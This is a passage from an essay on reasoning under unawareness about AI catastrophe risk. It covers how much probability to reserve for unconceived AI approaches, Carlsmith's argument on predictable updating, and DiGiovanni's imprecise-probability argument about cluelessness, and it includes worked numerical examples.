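|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five different approaches | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| The last two are both neural networks | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Two hand-written, three learned from data | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
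| One observation a year for 70 years | 70 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The yearly count estimates the chance that next year's leading approach will be new, so its figures should be lower than the others. The rest of the variation comes from judgements about what counts as the same approach and how strongly past novelty should lead us to expect more. With five different approaches and θ at 1, Zabell's rule can give a probability anywhere from one in six to nearly 1, depending on α.

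The assumption about order is also doubtful for AI. Schipper explains that a novelty followed by something familiar must be as probable as the same two events in reverse order. That is reasonable if each draw happens in much the same way. But AI approaches tend to lead for years and then disappear, and today's companies search for new methods with far more money and computing power than researchers had in 1970.

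Even a reliable estimate would not be the size of the reserve, because an approach can be new to the list of leaders without being unconceived. Byrnes's brain-like AI has never led the field, but he has described it in some detail. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new approach will take over before AI becomes dangerously powerful, and a 40 percent chance that nobody has yet described that approach, the reserve should be

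0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Both factors are guesses, but people can argue about each one. Without this exercise, many people would probably set aside much less, as the participants in the fault-tree experiments did.

### Can anyone expect to change their mind in a known direction?

In 2023 Joe Carlsmith wrote that he and others became more worried about AI each time a company released a more capable model, even if they had expected the model to be about that good. He thought many of them were making a mistake, because a person who knows that future evidence will on average make them more worried should be more worried already.

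The words "on average" are important, because a Bayesian can often predict the direction of the next change. In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They put the probability of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, which gives 42 percent overall. They will therefore probably become more worried, but the likely increase is small and the unlikely decrease is large:

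(0.8 × 8 points) − (0.2 × 32 points) = 0

The same reasoning limits the chance anyone can assign to a large rise in their own credence. If someone's credence is now 5 percent, there can be at most a 50 percent chance that it will ever reach 10 percent, since a higher chance would push the average of their possible future credences above 5 percent. In general, the chance that a credence will grow x-fold is at most 1/x. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent should be at least 90 percent sure of never putting it at 10 percent.

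Carlsmith had broken this rule himself. In 2021 he gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together, these numbers implied that he expected to put the risk at only about 8 percent if he lived to see such AI. When he imagined facing machines more capable than people, he realised he would be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He advises people in this position to admit the mistake and not keep their new estimate low to match the old one.

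The rule is harder to apply when awareness grows because, as Pettigrew pointed out, nobody can take an average over ideas they haven't had. But a person has a credence in old claims such as "AI will cause a catastrophe", and will still have one after the next new idea. So they can ask whether they expect new ideas to raise or lower it, without knowing what those ideas will be. In the earlier example of agents and tools, merely thinking of text predictors lowered the probability of catastrophe by as much as ten points. That didn't violate the rule, because the person couldn't have predicted the change. If their last ten new ideas had all lowered their estimate, they might have reason to lower it now.

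This also helps set the size of the reserve. Suppose someone splits all their credence equally between reinforcement learning and brain copying. They are sure that within ten years they will think of another route and give it 20 percent. If they follow the ratio rule, reinforcement learning and brain copying will each fall from 50 percent to 40. Since they already know this, they should give each 40 percent today and reserve 20 percent for "something else". If they see only a 50 percent chance of having such an idea, the reserve should be 10 percent.

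So a person's reserve should be at least as large as the share of probability they expect, on average, to give to ideas they haven't had yet. For a rough guide, they can ask how much of their present credence belongs to hypotheses they hadn't formulated ten years ago. For many people who think about AI, the language-model path alone would make that share large. But a single decade, especially such an unusually eventful one, is a weak basis for generalizing.

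### Ranges instead of numbers

A person who has settled on a reserve still doesn't know what it contains. In the earlier case, someone gave catastrophe a probability of 0.1 on the paths they could list and kept 20 percent for the rest, so their overall estimate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.28. They could assume a probability of 0.5 on the unlisted paths and report 0.18, but they would have little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7. Defenders of imprecise probabilities would have them report the range, or a narrower one if they can justify it. On this view, a rational person may have a set of credences when the evidence doesn't single one out.

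DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to decisions. People who want to do the most good, counting every consequence equally however distant, can't conceive of many of the futures their actions might affect, and they know the others only in outline. DiGiovanni evaluates each action under every plausible way of filling in these outlines, which produces a range of expected values. He considers one action better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of them.

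DiGiovanni thinks the ranges are far too wide for that. Citing Roussos, he argues that whether an action does good or harm overall is especially sensitive to unknown factors when every consequence counts. People who try to improve the distant future have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made a good plan look bad. He doesn't trust intuition to do even slightly better than chance here, because its errors may be systematic.

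AI safety gives a simple illustration. Suppose a policy would cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.05 on the listed paths, which have 80 percent of the probability. On the unlisted paths it would change the probability by some unknown amount d. The overall change is

(0.8 × −0.05) + (0.2 × d) = −0.04 + 0.2d

If d could be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, the overall change is between −0.10 and +0.02, and DiGiovanni's test is inconclusive. If d is between −0.1 and 0.1, the policy reduces the risk in every case, and nobody has to choose a single value for d. But with a reserve of 50 percent, the test is inconclusive even for the narrower range, since the overall change is between −0.075 and +0.025. A larger reserve makes people less likely to overlook an unknown path, but it also leaves them with fewer clear decisions.

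The usual objection to imprecise probabilities is that they give too little guidance, and DiGiovanni's conclusion illustrates the problem. *Cluelessness*, his later summary of the argument, holds that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of all their consequences. On plausible assumptions, similar reasoning gives an impartial donor no reason to choose a charity that prevents malaria over one that grants wishes to sick children. Many people will take this as evidence that one of the premises is false.

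DiGiovanni requires anyone claiming to know which action is better to argue that an idealized agent, able to add up all the consequences, would favour that action. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that people might reach such a verdict indirectly. A patient who doesn't know how a treatment works can still have good reason to think that a better-informed person would choose it. Such reasoning helps if there is some independent sign of what the idealized agent would choose. For actions whose effects spread over millions of years, it is hard to say what that sign would be, since nobody has seen how any such action turned out.

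DiGiovanni could also answer that a lack of guidance doesn't make a precise number any less arbitrary. That is fair, but his conclusion depends on counting every consequence. A government deciding whether to require tests of new AI agents can reasonably focus mostly on the next ten or twenty years, when the listed paths are more likely to include what happens and people can find out whether a policy is doing harm. Unknown paths matter in that period too, but they are a reason to prefer policies the government can reverse, which is more guidance than suspending judgement would provide.
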